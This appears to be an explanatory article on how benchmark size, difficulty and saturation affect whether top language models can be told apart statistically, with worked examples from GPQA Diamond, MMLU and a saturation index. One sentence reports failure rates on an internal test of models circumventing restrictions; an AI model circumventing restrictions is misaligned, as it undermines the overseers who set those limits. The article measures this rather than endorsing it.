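# How benchmark difficulty, realism and saturation affect the ability to tell top language models apart

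## What it means for a benchmark to tell two models apart

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for marking the answers. Researchers give the same items to several large language models and compare the marks. These models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They learn from very large amounts of text and produce text or computer code in reply to a request. Most answers are marked right or wrong, and a model's score is the percentage of items it gets right. A leaderboard is a table of models in order of score.

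Benchmarks vary widely in size. Cameron Wolfe's *The Anatomy of an LLM Benchmark* describes many popular ones, including MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with about 16,000 questions in 57 subjects, and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. The AIME, an American mathematics competition that developers also use to test models, has 15 questions per exam.

Quite a few people act on small differences at the top of leaderboards. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, lists procurement specialists and business decision-makers among the users of evaluation reports, alongside the developers, deployers and outside evaluators who run the tests. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) adds policy and regulation. When a leaderboard shows one model at 90% and another at 88%, someone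 may well spend money based on that difference, so it matters whether the two points are more than luck.

### How much of a score is chance

The standard treatment for language models comes from Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Miller treats the items in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of questions that its makers could have asked. A different draw would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error is the typical size of that chance variation, and for a model that gets a fraction p of n right-or-wrong items correct it is

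SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

Because n sits under a square root, halving the error takes four times as many items. For the difference between two models' scores, the errors combine:

SE of the difference = √( SE_A² + SE_B² )

By convention, a difference counts as statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 times its standard error. Two equally good models would then show a "significant" gap about one time in twenty. Here is the 90% against 88% case, first on a short benchmark and then on a long one:

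| Items | SE of the 90% score | SE of the 88% score | SE of the difference | 95% range for the true lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.1 points | 2.3 points | 3.1 points | −4.1 to +8.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.30 points | 0.32 points | 0.44 points | +1.1 to +2.9 |

A benchmark tells two models apart when it shows a difference between them larger than chance would be likely to produce. Whether a two-point lead meets that standard depends on the number of items. On 200 items, the lead amounts to four questions, and the data are compatible with the lower-scoring model really being four points better. On 10,000 items, the same lead is four and a half standard errors, which chance almost never produces. The lead becomes statistically significant at roughly 1,900 items.

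The formula assumes that items are independent, but often they aren't. A reading test may ask a dozen questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage will miss several together. On one such test, DROP, Miller found that the proper standard error was three times the naive one. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) also argue in *Position* that error bars of this kind are fine for benchmarks with thousands of items but misstate the uncertainty for those with fewer than a few hundred, usually by understating it.

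The more comparisons a reader makes, the more likely it is that some difference will look real by chance. A leaderboard of twenty models has nineteen gaps between neighbours, and at a false alarm rate of one in twenty, one of them could easily look real by accident. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for this sort of analysis, re-examined one public leaderboard with a correction for multiple comparisons and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant.

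### Comparing item by item

The calculation above uses only the two averages. A paired comparison is better at telling the models apart if both answered the same items and the item-by-item results are available.

In the 200-item example, most items don't help to choose between the models, because both got them right or both got them wrong. If the leading model alone solves 11 of the remaining items and the other alone solves 7, the four-question lead has a standard error close to √18, or 4.2 questions, which is 2.1 points. The unpaired formula gave 3.1 points because it in effect treats the two models' mistakes as independent, in which case they would disagree on about 39 items, not 18.

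Real models' mistakes are correlated because models mostly find the same questions hard, and pairing removes this shared difficulty from the comparison. Wang (2025) compares this to exams in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, last year's exam may have been easier, but that can't explain the gap if both take the same exam. Across more than a hundred thousand pairs of models, Wang found that on many benchmarks the paired standard error of a difference is about equal to the standard error of one model's score (2.1 points in the example).

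The sharper comparison still doesn't separate the two models, because eighteen coin flips split 11 to 7, or more unevenly, nearly half the time. The small-sample warning applies especially here. If the models had disagreed on only four items and the same model had won all four, the formula would put its lead just past the significance threshold, even though four coin flips all land the same way one time in eight.

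Miller's own illustration uses two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought, on three real benchmarks:

- On MATH, with 5,000 problems, Galleon leads by 2.5 points. The paired 95% range is 1.2 to 3.8.
- On HumanEval, with 164 programming problems, Dreadnought leads by 3.1, but the range runs from 7.2 points in its favour to 1.0 against.
- On MGSM, Dreadnought leads by 2.7, with a range from 6.1 in its favour to 0.7 against. MGSM has 2,500 questions, but they are 250 problems in several languages each, so it is a much smaller test than it looks.

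Dreadnought leads Galleon two to one in wins, and its winning margins are wider, but only Galleon's lead can be distinguished from chance.

Miller calculates that a paired comparison needs about 969 items to detect a true difference of three points four times out of five, at the usual false alarm rate. The inputs are hypothetical, though Miller considers them reasonable, and he recommends that new benchmarks have at least 1,000 questions. Many well-known benchmarks have far fewer. Pairing also has a drawback, since it requires item-level results and gives an error bar for each pair of models rather than for each model, which is hard to show in a leaderboard column.

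### Repeated runs

A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same model can solve an item in one run and fail it in the next. Averaging scores over several runs of the whole benchmark reduces this noise, but it doesn't reduce the other source of error, which is chance in which items the benchmark contains.

Wang gives an example where luck comes only from the choice of questions. Two models answer 100 true-or-false questions, and one gets 50 right while the other gets 52. Their answers involve no randomness, so repeating the test would always give the same scores. The second model is still not reliably better, because a different set of 100 questions could easily have reversed the order.

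How much repetition helps depends on how much of the noise comes from the runs and how much from the choice of items. Miller shows that if a model's chances of answering the items correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, run-to-run noise makes up two thirds of the variance (the square of the standard error) of a single model's score. Averaging two runs removes a third of the variance, four runs half, and six runs five ninths, but no number of runs removes more than two thirds. In another of Miller's examples, a paired comparison on 198 items can reliably detect a gap of 13.2 points with one run per model and 7.5 points with ten. By the same formula, infinitely many runs would lower that to about 6.6 points, so detecting a smaller gap would require more items.

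In Wang's measurements, run-to-run noise is typically the larger of the two noise components when the comparison is paired, so averaging over repeated runs can help a lot. On HumanEval, two typical models scoring around 50% must differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison of single runs to reach significance. Pairing or averaging alone lowers this threshold to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Achieving the same reduction only by adding problems would require a test roughly thirteen times as large.

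The spread between runs is only part of the error, and Wang criticises published benchmarks for treating it as the whole. NIST's *New Report*, which presents the agency's statistical guidance, draws the corresponding distinction between accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions and accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider universe. Sometimes only the fixed questions matter, as in Wang's examples of a driving theory test with a published question list and famous open problems. But someone choosing a model for work it has not yet done needs to know its accuracy on the wider universe.

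### Comparing whole rankings

Much of the evidence on benchmarks concerns whether two benchmarks rank many models in the same order. A rank correlation measures this agreement on a scale from 1 for identical orders to −1 for exactly opposite ones. Kendall's tau is a rank correlation based on counting the pairs of models that the two benchmarks put in the same order and the pairs they put in opposite orders.

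If an old benchmark ranks four models W, X, Y, Z and a new one ranks them W, Y, X, Z, five of the six pairs of models are in the same order on both lists, and one pair, X and Y, is reversed. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number reversed, divided by the total number of pairs, which here gives (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Spearman's coefficient, the other common measure, is based on how far each model moves in the ranking. It gives 0.8 for the same two lists, so the two measures are not interchangeable.

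Tau doesn't account for where in the ranking a swap occurs. It would still be 0.67 if W and X had swapped instead, although a change of leader usually matters more than a change in the middle. Tau also ignores the size of the gaps between models. If the difference between X and Y could be due to chance on both benchmarks, their swap is no evidence that the benchmarks disagree.

### Saturation and stagnation

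People call a benchmark "saturated" when it is no longer useful for comparing the best models. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, uses roughly this definition. Akhtar and colleagues use a stricter one, under which the top models must be statistically indistinguishable and their scores must also be close to the highest level the benchmark allows, as judged from the best scores anyone has achieved. If the top models are indistinguishable but well short of that ceiling, they call it stagnation. They also turn their definition of saturation into a numerical index.

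The stricter usage is worth keeping because it distinguishes benchmarks that can no longer separate top models from those that still might. If five models all score about 95%, they have almost nothing left to get right, and better models will not spread the scores out. A cluster at 30% may instead reflect a shared weakness, a test too short to resolve the models, or faulty items, and a new kind of model could break the tie without any change to the test. The line is hard to draw, as Akhtar and colleagues admit, because nobody knows exactly where a benchmark's ceiling is.

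Reaching human level is different from both. Wolfe reports that experts in the relevant sciences scored 65% on the 448-question version of GPQA. A model that scores 70% and one that scores 85% have both beaten the experts, but the benchmark still separates them easily. Saturation isn't necessarily bad, either. If the benchmark measured a skill well, saturation may just mean that the models have mastered that skill.

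### The claim to be tested

Developers usually respond to a worn-out benchmark by writing a better one, and there is a fair amount of agreement on what makes a benchmark better. Wolfe lists harder items, corrected items and a broader range of topics as common improvements, and adds that items should be as realistic as possible, such as coding tasks taken from programmers' real working sessions. This advice implies that harder, more varied and more realistic items are better at telling strong models apart.

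However, not all the reasons for the advice support that claim. Difficulty directly affects how well a benchmark separates models, but the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a benchmark can be too hard for comparing models as well as too easy. It argues for variety because varied items keep a shared quirk from swaying the result and support broader conclusions. Wolfe argues for realism because a score should reflect what a model can do in the real world. Those are good reasons to want a varied, realistic test, but two top models could still tie on it.

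A benchmark with fewer items measures the gap between two models less precisely. Wang observes that benchmarks for agents (models that carry out a task over many steps, often on a computer) often have fewer than 1,000 items, and Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, has fewer than 100. All else equal, going from 1,000 items to 100 roughly triples the standard error, so the smaller benchmark would have to triple the gap between two models to tell them apart as well as the larger one.

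## Why scores near the maximum stop showing differences

The number of items in a benchmark determines how large the gap between two models' scores must be to count as a real difference. As scores approach 100%, the same difference in quality produces a smaller gap, which is called the ceiling effect.

Scores near the maximum show little difference between models partly because a better model can only gain a lead on items the weaker one gets wrong. If the weaker model gets 500 of 1,000 items wrong, the better one can lead by up to 50 percentage points, but if it gets only 10 wrong, the lead can't exceed one point.

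### From ability to score

To make "the same difference in quality" precise, one needs a measure of quality that doesn't itself run out at 100%. Ghosh (2026), in *When the Test Stops Telling the Truth*, points to item response theory, a method from the psychology of testing. It gives each test-taker an ability and each item a difficulty, both on the same scale. In the simplest version,

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

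On a graph, this is an S-shaped curve called the logistic curve. When a model's ability equals the item's difficulty, its chance of success is 50%. One more unit of ability raises that to 73%, a gain of 23 points. A model three units above the item's difficulty already succeeds 95.3% of the time, and one more unit raises that only to 98.2%. The curve also flattens at the bottom, where models fail nearly everything, which is called the floor effect.

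This scale is measured in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of success. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 50% chance means odds of 1, 95% means 19, and 99% means 99. If one model is 0.5 ahead of another in log-odds, its odds of success are about 1.65 times the other's on every item, easy or hard.

### The gap shrinks faster than the error

Take a benchmark of 1,000 equally difficult items and two models that are 0.5 apart in ability. The table shows what happens to this pair as the items get easier for both of them:

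| First model | Second model | Gap | SE of the difference | Gap in standard errors | Items needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62.2% | 12.2 points | 2.2 points | 5.6 | about 125 |
| 95% | 96.9% | 1.9 points | 0.88 points | 2.2 | about 820 |
| 99% | 99.4% | 0.4 points | 0.40 points | 1.0 | about 4,000 |

At a score of 50%, the lead would be obvious. At 95%, the expected lead is only just statistically significant, and because actual results vary around the expected value, the test would show a significant lead only about 58% of the time. At 99%, it would do so about one time in six.

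The standard error also shrinks near the ceiling, but more slowly than the gap between models. Between the first row and the last, the standard error falls by a factor of 5.5 and the gap by a factor of 31. For two models of similar ability, the gap is roughly the difference in ability times p(1 − p), where p is the score, while the standard error is proportional to the square root of p(1 − p). So if the failure rate near the ceiling drops to a quarter of what it was, the gap also drops to about a quarter, but the standard error only drops to about half, which makes the gap about half as many standard errors as before.

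In the last two rows, the better model fails nearly 40% less often than the weaker one. Detecting a reduction of that size requires enough items for the weaker model to fail about 40 times. That takes 820 items if the weaker model scores 95%, and 4,000 if it scores 99%.

The example assumes that the two models' results are independent and that all items are equally difficult. Pairing the results item by item wouldn't help here, because pairing removes the effect of differences in difficulty, and these items have none. Real benchmarks mix easy and hard items, which makes models with a given score harder to tell apart. Suppose both models always solve 900 of the 1,000 items, and the first model solves half of the other 100. It scores 95%, as in the second row. The second model solves 62 of the hard items and scores 96.2%. Even with pairing, this lead is 1.8 standard errors, compared to 2.2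 when the items were equally difficult. Ghosh describes the same problem, saying that as a benchmark saturates, almost all the remaining signal is in a few hard items, and the easy ones dilute it.

### Bunching has more than one cause

MMLU scores collected by Ghosh show the bunching on a real benchmark. From 2020 to 2022, five well-known models scored between 43.9% (GPT-3) and about 70% (GPT-3.5). In 2024 and 2025, seven leading models all scored between 88.5% and 92.5%, a spread of 4 points, down from about 26.

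The ceiling probably doesn't explain all of this narrowing. In log-odds, the spread fell from about 1.1 to about 0.5, which suggests that the later models were also closer to each other in ability. But this calculation assumes that a perfect model would score 100%. If faulty answers in the test cap scores at around 94%, the two spreads are about equal in log-odds, and the ceiling would explain all of the narrowing.

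Ghosh also writes that when the best model scores 92% and the next one 91%, the gap is mostly measurement noise. That would be true on a test with 198 questions, where the gap is about a third of a standard error, but on MMLU, which has roughly 16,000 questions, the same gap is 3.2 standard errors.

### Counting errors instead of successes

A small gap near the top can matter a lot in practice. A model that improves from 98% to 99% makes half as many mistakes, which means 100 instead of 200 when sorting 10,000 documents. The effect is larger for work with many steps. If a job requires 50 correct steps in a row and errors are independent, a model that gets 98% of steps right finishes the job about 36% of the time, compared with about 60% for a model that gets 99% right. In log-odds, going from 98% to 99% is about as big an improvement as going from 50% to 67%.

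Reporting error rates helps near the maximum, because success rates of 98% and 99% look nearly the same, while error rates of 2% and 1% clearly differ. The ratio of error rates also reflects differences in ability when the gap in points no longer does. In the example above, the second model's error rate was about 0.6 times the first's whether the first scored 95% or 99%, even though the gap shrank from 1.9 points to 0.4.

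Comparing error rates instead of accuracy doesn't make a lead statistically significant, because the gap and its standard error stay the same. On a 198-item test, scores of 98% and 99% mean four errors and two. The higher-scoring model made half as many errors, but the difference is only two questions, and its true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from a tenth of the other model's to nearly three times as high. On 10,000 items, the same scores mean 200 errors and 100, and the plausible range for the reduction is roughly 36% to 61%. A drop from 2% to 1% becomes statistically significant at around 1,100 items, when the weaker model has made about 23 errors.

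OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 release page for the model of that name, reports that the model fails 4.2% of the time on an internal test of hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact), compared with 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The ratio of about three is a fair summary if the test has at least around 90 items, the size at which a gap that wide becomes significant. On an internal test of whether models circumvent restrictions, the failure rates are 0.00% and 0.29%. This ratio is infinite but not very informative, because a rate of 0.29% could be one failure in about 345 attempts or 29 failures in 10,000, and only the second would be good evidence that the models differ.

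The standard error formula also misleads at a score of 100%, where it gives zero, as though the result were certain. By a common rule of thumb, the true failure rate after n attempts without a failure could still be as high as about 3/n. A model that answered all 198 questions on a test correctly might therefore get about 1.5% of similar questions wrong.

### GPQA Diamond in late 2026

GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, is a good current example. OpenAI's release page gives scores for six leading models from three companies. The ranges below come from the simple standard error formula.

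| Model | Developer | Score | Questions missed (approx.) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 96.0% | 8 | 93.3–98.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 95.3% | 9 | 92.4–98.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 94.6% | 11 | 91.5–97.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 93.7% | 12 | 90.3–97.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 93.7% | 12 | 90.3–97.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 92.6% | 15 | 89.0–96.2% |

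By this calculation, the test doesn't separate any of the fifteen possible pairs. The widest gap, between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, is 3.4 points, or about seven questions, which is 1.5 standard errors. GPT-6 Astra made only about half as many errors as Claude Fable 5 on these 198 questions, but that comparison makes the difference look much better supported than it is. Confirming GPT-6 Astra's 0.7-point lead over Gemini 3.8 Flash would take about 6,500 questions.

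The simple formula isn't ideal for so few errors. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative that behaves better near 0% and 100%, gives 92.3% to 98.0% for GPT-6 Astra and 88.1% to 95.5% for Claude Fable 5, which still overlap. Most of the scores don't correspond to a whole number of questions out of 198, which suggests that they are averages over several runs. Averaging would make the true ranges a little narrower. But OpenAI reports each model's best score at any effort setting, which is roughly how much the model reasons before it answers, and picking the best of several noisy scores tends to raise the result.

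A paired comparison might barely separate the top model from the bottom one. A net lead of seven questions would be statistically significant only if the two models disagreed on nine questions or fewer, for example if GPT-6 Astra alone solved eight and Claude Fable 5 alone solved one. That's possible, because strong models may well miss mostly the same questions. But picking out the widest of fifteen gaps calls for a correction for multiple comparisons, and an eight-to-one split would no longer be significant after that correction.

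The same test still works well on weaker models. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4*, the page for a family of small models, gives GPQA Diamond scores of 84.3%, 82.3%, 58.6% and 43.4% for the four sizes. The two smallest are 15.2 points apart, which is 3.1 standard errors. In log-odds, they differ by 0.61, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 differ by 0.65. So a similar difference in ability gives a clear result in the middle of the scale and an unclear one near the top. (The comparison is rough. These are multiple-choice questions, and allowing for lucky guesses would widen the difference between the small models. Allowing for faulty questions would widen the one at the top.)

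Developers seem to be moving on from GPQA Diamond. The November 2026 benchmark tables in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and on Google DeepMind's page for Gemini 4 Carbon don't include it. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, now lists it under "Legacy Evaluations" in its description of its methods, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, along with MMLU-Pro and AIME 2025. The science part of the company's current index consists of two smaller tests, with 70 and 40 tasks.

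### Mastered tasks and hidden differences

If models tied near the maximum score have mastered everything a user needs, the user can choose between them on price or speed. One way to check for mastery is to write new questions of the same kind. By 2024, the best models scored about 97% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Ghosh describes how the company Scale AI then wrote a new test, GSM1k, in the same style and at the same difficulty. The leading models' scores barely dropped, as expected if they could really do this sort of mathematics. Some other models, notably versions of Phi and Mistral, dropped by up to about 8 points, so their GSM8K scores had overstated their ability.

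The tie on GPQA Diamond is harder to interpret, because hardly anyone needs a model to answer multiple-choice science questions. People usually want help with scientific work, and the same models are far apart on that. Terminal-Bench-Science consists of 70 scientific research tasks that a model carries out on a computer through typed commands. In OpenAI's table, GPT-6 Astra solves 64.6% of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solves 22.4%, a gap of 42 points, which is 5.6 standard errors even with only 70 tasks. The same two models are 1.4 points apart on GPQA Diamond. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 are 31 points apart on Terminal-Bench-Science and 1.1 points apart on GPQA Diamond.

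Some of that gap could come from differences in how testers run the tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 52.6% in the tables from OpenAI and Anthropic, but only 43.3% in the one from Google DeepMind, which uses results from Artificial Analysis. That nine-point difference is large, but much smaller than the 42-point gap. A more serious caveat is that the research tasks also require planning and computer skills, so the gap doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra knows much more science than GPT-5.6 Sol. It does show that the two models tied on GPQA Diamond even though they differ greatly in how useful they are to a scientist.

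A tie can also hide the fact that each model is stronger in a different field. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one index, with separate versions for particular fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra has the highest mathematics score so far, at 170, but trails Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering by 164 to 167. The two models' GPQA Diamond scores of 96.0% and 93.7% don't show this difference, which matters to a user choosing between them for a particular kind of work.

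Sometimes only one model scores near the maximum. OpenAI writes that GPT-6 Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, a test of solving unfamiliar interactive puzzles, with a score of 99.9%. The next-best model in its table, Claude Opus 5, scores 30.2%. OpenAI changed two settings for its own run, though it says it didn't change them specifically for this test. The benchmark still separates the top models easily, so it isn't saturated by the stricter definition from Akhtar and colleagues. But it can no longer measure improvement on GPT-6 Astra, because even a much better successor could lead by at most 0.1 percentage points.

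## How saturation is measured and how common it is

To find out how many benchmarks besides GPQA Diamond have stopped separating the top models, researchers need a rule they can apply to published scores. They could track whether the record score on each benchmark is still rising, or look at how close together the best models' scores are at a given time.

### Record scores over time

Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, tracked record scores. They took results for 3,765 benchmarks in language processing and computer vision from Papers With Code, a website that collected published results. Many benchmarks had too few results to show a trend, so they kept only record curves with at least five entries over at least a year. That left 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks, some of which have more than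 one scoring measure. A clustering program then sorted the curves into three shapes:

- 460 curves (43%) rose fairly steadily.
- 378 (35%) rose early and then levelled off.
- 241 (22%) stayed nearly flat for a long time and then rose sharply.

A benchmark's curve can level off without the benchmark being saturated. Ott and colleagues point out that the record may also stop rising because the technology has stalled or because researchers have lost interest in the benchmark, and the curves don't show which. Anyone who had looked at one of the late risers during its flat stretch might have concluded that the benchmark had reached its limit.

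Missing data can also make a curve look flat. From a sample of 365 papers, Ott and colleagues estimated that the website held about a third of all record results. Only 14 papers in the sample contained a record, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 54%. A record score also describes only the best model. If it stays at 90% while the next-best model scores 80%, the benchmark still separates the two easily.

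### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues compared the top models with each other. They found 190 benchmarks in 61 model reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and other developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept the text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had public documentation, clear scoring rules and reasonably current leaderboards. They then added some from highly cited papers and targeted searches, partly to have enough multilingual and open-ended benchmarks for comparison. The final list has 60 benchmarks, from old ones such as MMLU to recent ones such as Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many fields.

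For each benchmark, the researchers recorded the five highest scores and calculated a saturation index S:

R = (highest score − fifth-highest score) / SE of the difference

S = exp(−R²)

If the first and fifth models have the same score, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap grows relative to its standard error, the index falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues label an index of 0.9 or more "very high" saturation, 0.7 to 0.9 "high", 0.3 to 0.7 "moderate", 0.01 to 0.3 "low" and below 0.01 "very low". An index of 0.7 corresponds to a gap of 0.6 standard errors, and 0.9 to a gap of 0.32.

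By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks have high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, is one of the 14. Its top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, which gives an index of 0.92.

### The square root of the number of items

Akhtar and colleagues calculate the index's standard error by dividing by the square root of the number of items n, where the usual formula divides by n. They treat a benchmark with 500 items as if it had about 22, which makes the standard error 4.7 times as large as usual. They treat one with 10,000 items as if it had 100, which makes the standard error 10 times as large.

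Suppose the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 90% on 14,042 items, the size of MMLU's test set. If the square root of the number of items is used as the sample size, the standard error of the difference is 3.7 points, so the two-point gap is 0.54 standard errors and the index is about 0.75, or "high". If the full number is used, as in the usual formula, the standard error is 0.34 points, the gap is 5.9 standard errors and the index is practically zero. The index therefore rates the benchmark as hardly able to tell the two models apart when the usual formula leaves almost no doubt that the first is better.

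Akhtar and colleagues work through five real benchmarks. The last two columns below show what happens to their figures when all the items count:

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between 1st and 5th | Published index | Gap in usual SEs | Index with all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.6 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | 2.9 | 0.0002 |
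| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | 4.2 | practically 0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | 8.7 | practically 0 |

LiveCodeBench, a programming test, counts as highly saturated, but its first and fifth models differ by 2.9 standard errors, which is still barely significant after correcting for the ten possible pairs among five models. The published analysis rightly treats Humanity's Last Exam as a benchmark that still separates models well. But by the analysis's own enlarged standard error, the 11.4-point gap on that exam is only 1.2 standard errors, below the 1.96 the paper requires for telling models apart.

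Counting all the items wouldn't fix the index by itself, because the labels would then understate saturation rather than overstate it. The index for MATH-500 would be 0.14, which means "low" saturation, even though the gap there is not significant by the usual formula. Even if five models were equally good, luck would typically put the highest score about 1.6 standard errors above the lowest (assuming independent errors), giving an index of about 0.07.

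So the enlarged standard error and the strict cut-off for "high" partly cancel out. On a benchmark with about 116 items they cancel exactly, and an index of 0.7 or more means the same as "not statistically significant". On 1,000 items, gaps of up to 3.4 ordinary standard errors count as "high" saturation, and on 14,042 items, gaps of up to 6.5 do. The index therefore exaggerates saturation most on the largest benchmarks.

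### Does the choice matter?

Akhtar and colleagues say they use the square root of the number of items because the full number would make the index depend too strongly on test size, while leaving size out would ignore measurement error. They also tested both alternatives. When they used the full number, the ranking of benchmarks by saturation stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) kept the same label. When they ignored test size, the rank correlation was 0.88 and 23.3% kept their label. They report that most of the changes were between neighbouring labels.

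A high rank correlation supports comparisons between benchmarks, such as whether LiveBench is more saturated than TruthfulQA. It doesn't help much in estimating how common saturation is, because all the index values can rise or fall together without changing the order. Counting all items would lower the index of every benchmark whose first and fifth scores differ, so the figure of 29 saturated benchmarks out of 60 could only fall. Ignoring test size would raise every benchmark's index, and Humanity's Last Exam would get 0.97, or "very high" saturation. The finding that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated therefore depends partly on how much weight the index gives to test size.

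A larger error bar has some justification, because leaderboard scores contain errors that the usual formula leaves out and that extra items don't reduce, such as those from differences in prompts or settings between testers. But these errors depend on how the testers ran the models, and they give no reason to base the error bar's size on the square root of the number of items.

The square root does make the index less sensitive to mistakes in the data. The paper's example table lists 564 items for GPQA Diamond, which has 198. With the top scores in that table (87.7% and 82.9%), the index is 0.80 for 564 items and 0.88 for 198, so the label is "high" either way. If the index used the full number of items instead of its square root, the same mistake would move it from 0.16 to below 0.01.

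### Bunching below the ceiling

The index measures how tightly the top scores are bunched, but not whether they are near the ceiling, which the stricter definition of saturation also requires. Akhtar and colleagues estimate the ceiling as the best observed score, so the best model is always at the estimated ceiling, whether it scores 99% or 30%.

LiveBench, whose makers regularly update its questions to keep them out of training data, has the highest index of the five worked examples. Its top models score only about 79%, which Akhtar and colleagues interpret as stagnation. The 29 benchmarks with an index of at least 0.7 therefore include some that have stagnated but are not saturated, and the index alone doesn't show how many. In slides from June 2026, Akhtar and colleagues give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, as an example of stagnation that ended when a new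 kind of model pulled ahead of the others.

The index also ignores the three scores between the first and the fifth. If four models score 90% on a 1,000-item benchmark and the fifth scores 70%, the index is about 0.01, near the bottom of the "low" range, even though the top four are tied. Using the third-best model instead of the fifth ranked the benchmarks in a similar order (a rank correlation of 0.92 again), but fewer than half of them kept their saturation label.

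In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) applied the same index to seven writing benchmarks, including tests of story-writing, poetry and humour. Six showed high saturation, mostly with top scores well below the maximum. The mathematics benchmarks with high saturation all had near-perfect top scores. Among question-answering benchmarks, two with more ambiguous questions, Natural Questions and QuAC, also had top scores bunched well below 100%.

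Majumdar argues that such tasks have a real ceiling below 100%. The argument starts from how much of the uncertainty about the right output a prompt can remove. In the notation of information theory, this share is

R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the target output Y, and I(X;Y) is the part of it that disappears once one knows the prompt X. For an arithmetic problem, the prompt settles the answer and R* is 1. For a short story, the best output also depends on the reader's taste. If the prompt doesn't reveal that taste, no model can reliably match it, however large the model is. Some of the missing information could go into a longer prompt, such as a description of the reader's preferences. Majumdar argues that the rest has no fixed value at all, which leaves a permanent gap.

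If this is right, a writing benchmark on which the best models all score 80% may be saturated in the strict sense, because 80% could be as high as any model can go. But similar scores aren't strong evidence of this. Current models might share a weakness that later ones will overcome, or the judges might rarely give full marks. The proof sets a limit on how much information a model's output can contain about the target text, not on the mark a judge will give.

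The formula also suits writing benchmarks poorly. It assumes that every item is right or wrong, but writing tests usually use graded marks, which vary less. If a model averages 80 out of 100 and its marks for individual pieces typically vary by 10 points, the formula assumes they vary by 40. The standard error would then be four times too large, in addition to the enlargement from the square root, and both effects raise the index. Some of these writing benchmarks may therefore separate the top models better than their indices indicate.

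### Size and age

Akhtar and colleagues also examined which benchmarks are most prone to saturation, using a statistical model that considered many properties together. The number of items and the age of the benchmark had the most consistent links to the index, which was lower for larger benchmarks and higher for older ones.

The link between benchmark size and the index is at least partly built into the formula. If the top and fifth scores are 92% and 90%, the index is 0.98 with 100 items, 0.93 with 1,000, 0.75 with 14,042 and 0.46 with 100,000. Larger benchmarks would therefore tend to have a lower index even if the gaps between top models, in percentage points, were the same on small and large benchmarks.

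The formula doesn't guarantee that larger tests have a lower index, because small tests spread equally good models further apart by chance, which widens the gap and lowers the index. A fairer check would compare the number of items with the gap in points, or with a version of the index that leaves out test size. More items do help to separate models, but that follows from the standard error formula, and the study adds little independent evidence for it. The same problem affects the statistical model, which accounts for about 88% of the variation in the index partly because it uses the number of items to predict a quantity calculated from the number of items.

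The evidence that saturation increases with a benchmark's age is weak, although it doesn't have this problem. The average index was 0.51 for benchmarks less than two years old, 0.52 for those between two and five years old, and 0.60 for older ones. The share with an index of at least 0.7 was 42.9% in the youngest group and 54.5% in the oldest. If each group has about twenty benchmarks, the standard error of that difference is around 16 points, larger than the difference. Akhtar and colleagues say the trend is not statistically significant, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of failures in safety evaluation, calls it suggestive and warns against reading it as a law of benchmark ageing.

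Epoch AI writes that benchmarks tend to saturate much sooner, within one to three years. If that were true of these 60 benchmarks by this index, nearly all those over five years old would score at least 0.7, but only slightly more than half do. The disagreement may come partly from different meanings of "saturate" and partly from out-of-date leaderboards, which could still show wide gaps between models that nobody uses any more. The youngest benchmarks fit Epoch AI's claim better, since more than 40% of them reached 0.7 in under two years.

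### Private tests, answer formats and expert authors

The other comparisons test common ideas about how to make a benchmark last:

| Property | Benchmarks compared | Result | Main complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the test | 52 public, 8 private | No clear difference | Very few private benchmarks |
| Answer format | 28 closed (such as multiple choice), 31 open | No meaningful difference | None from age |
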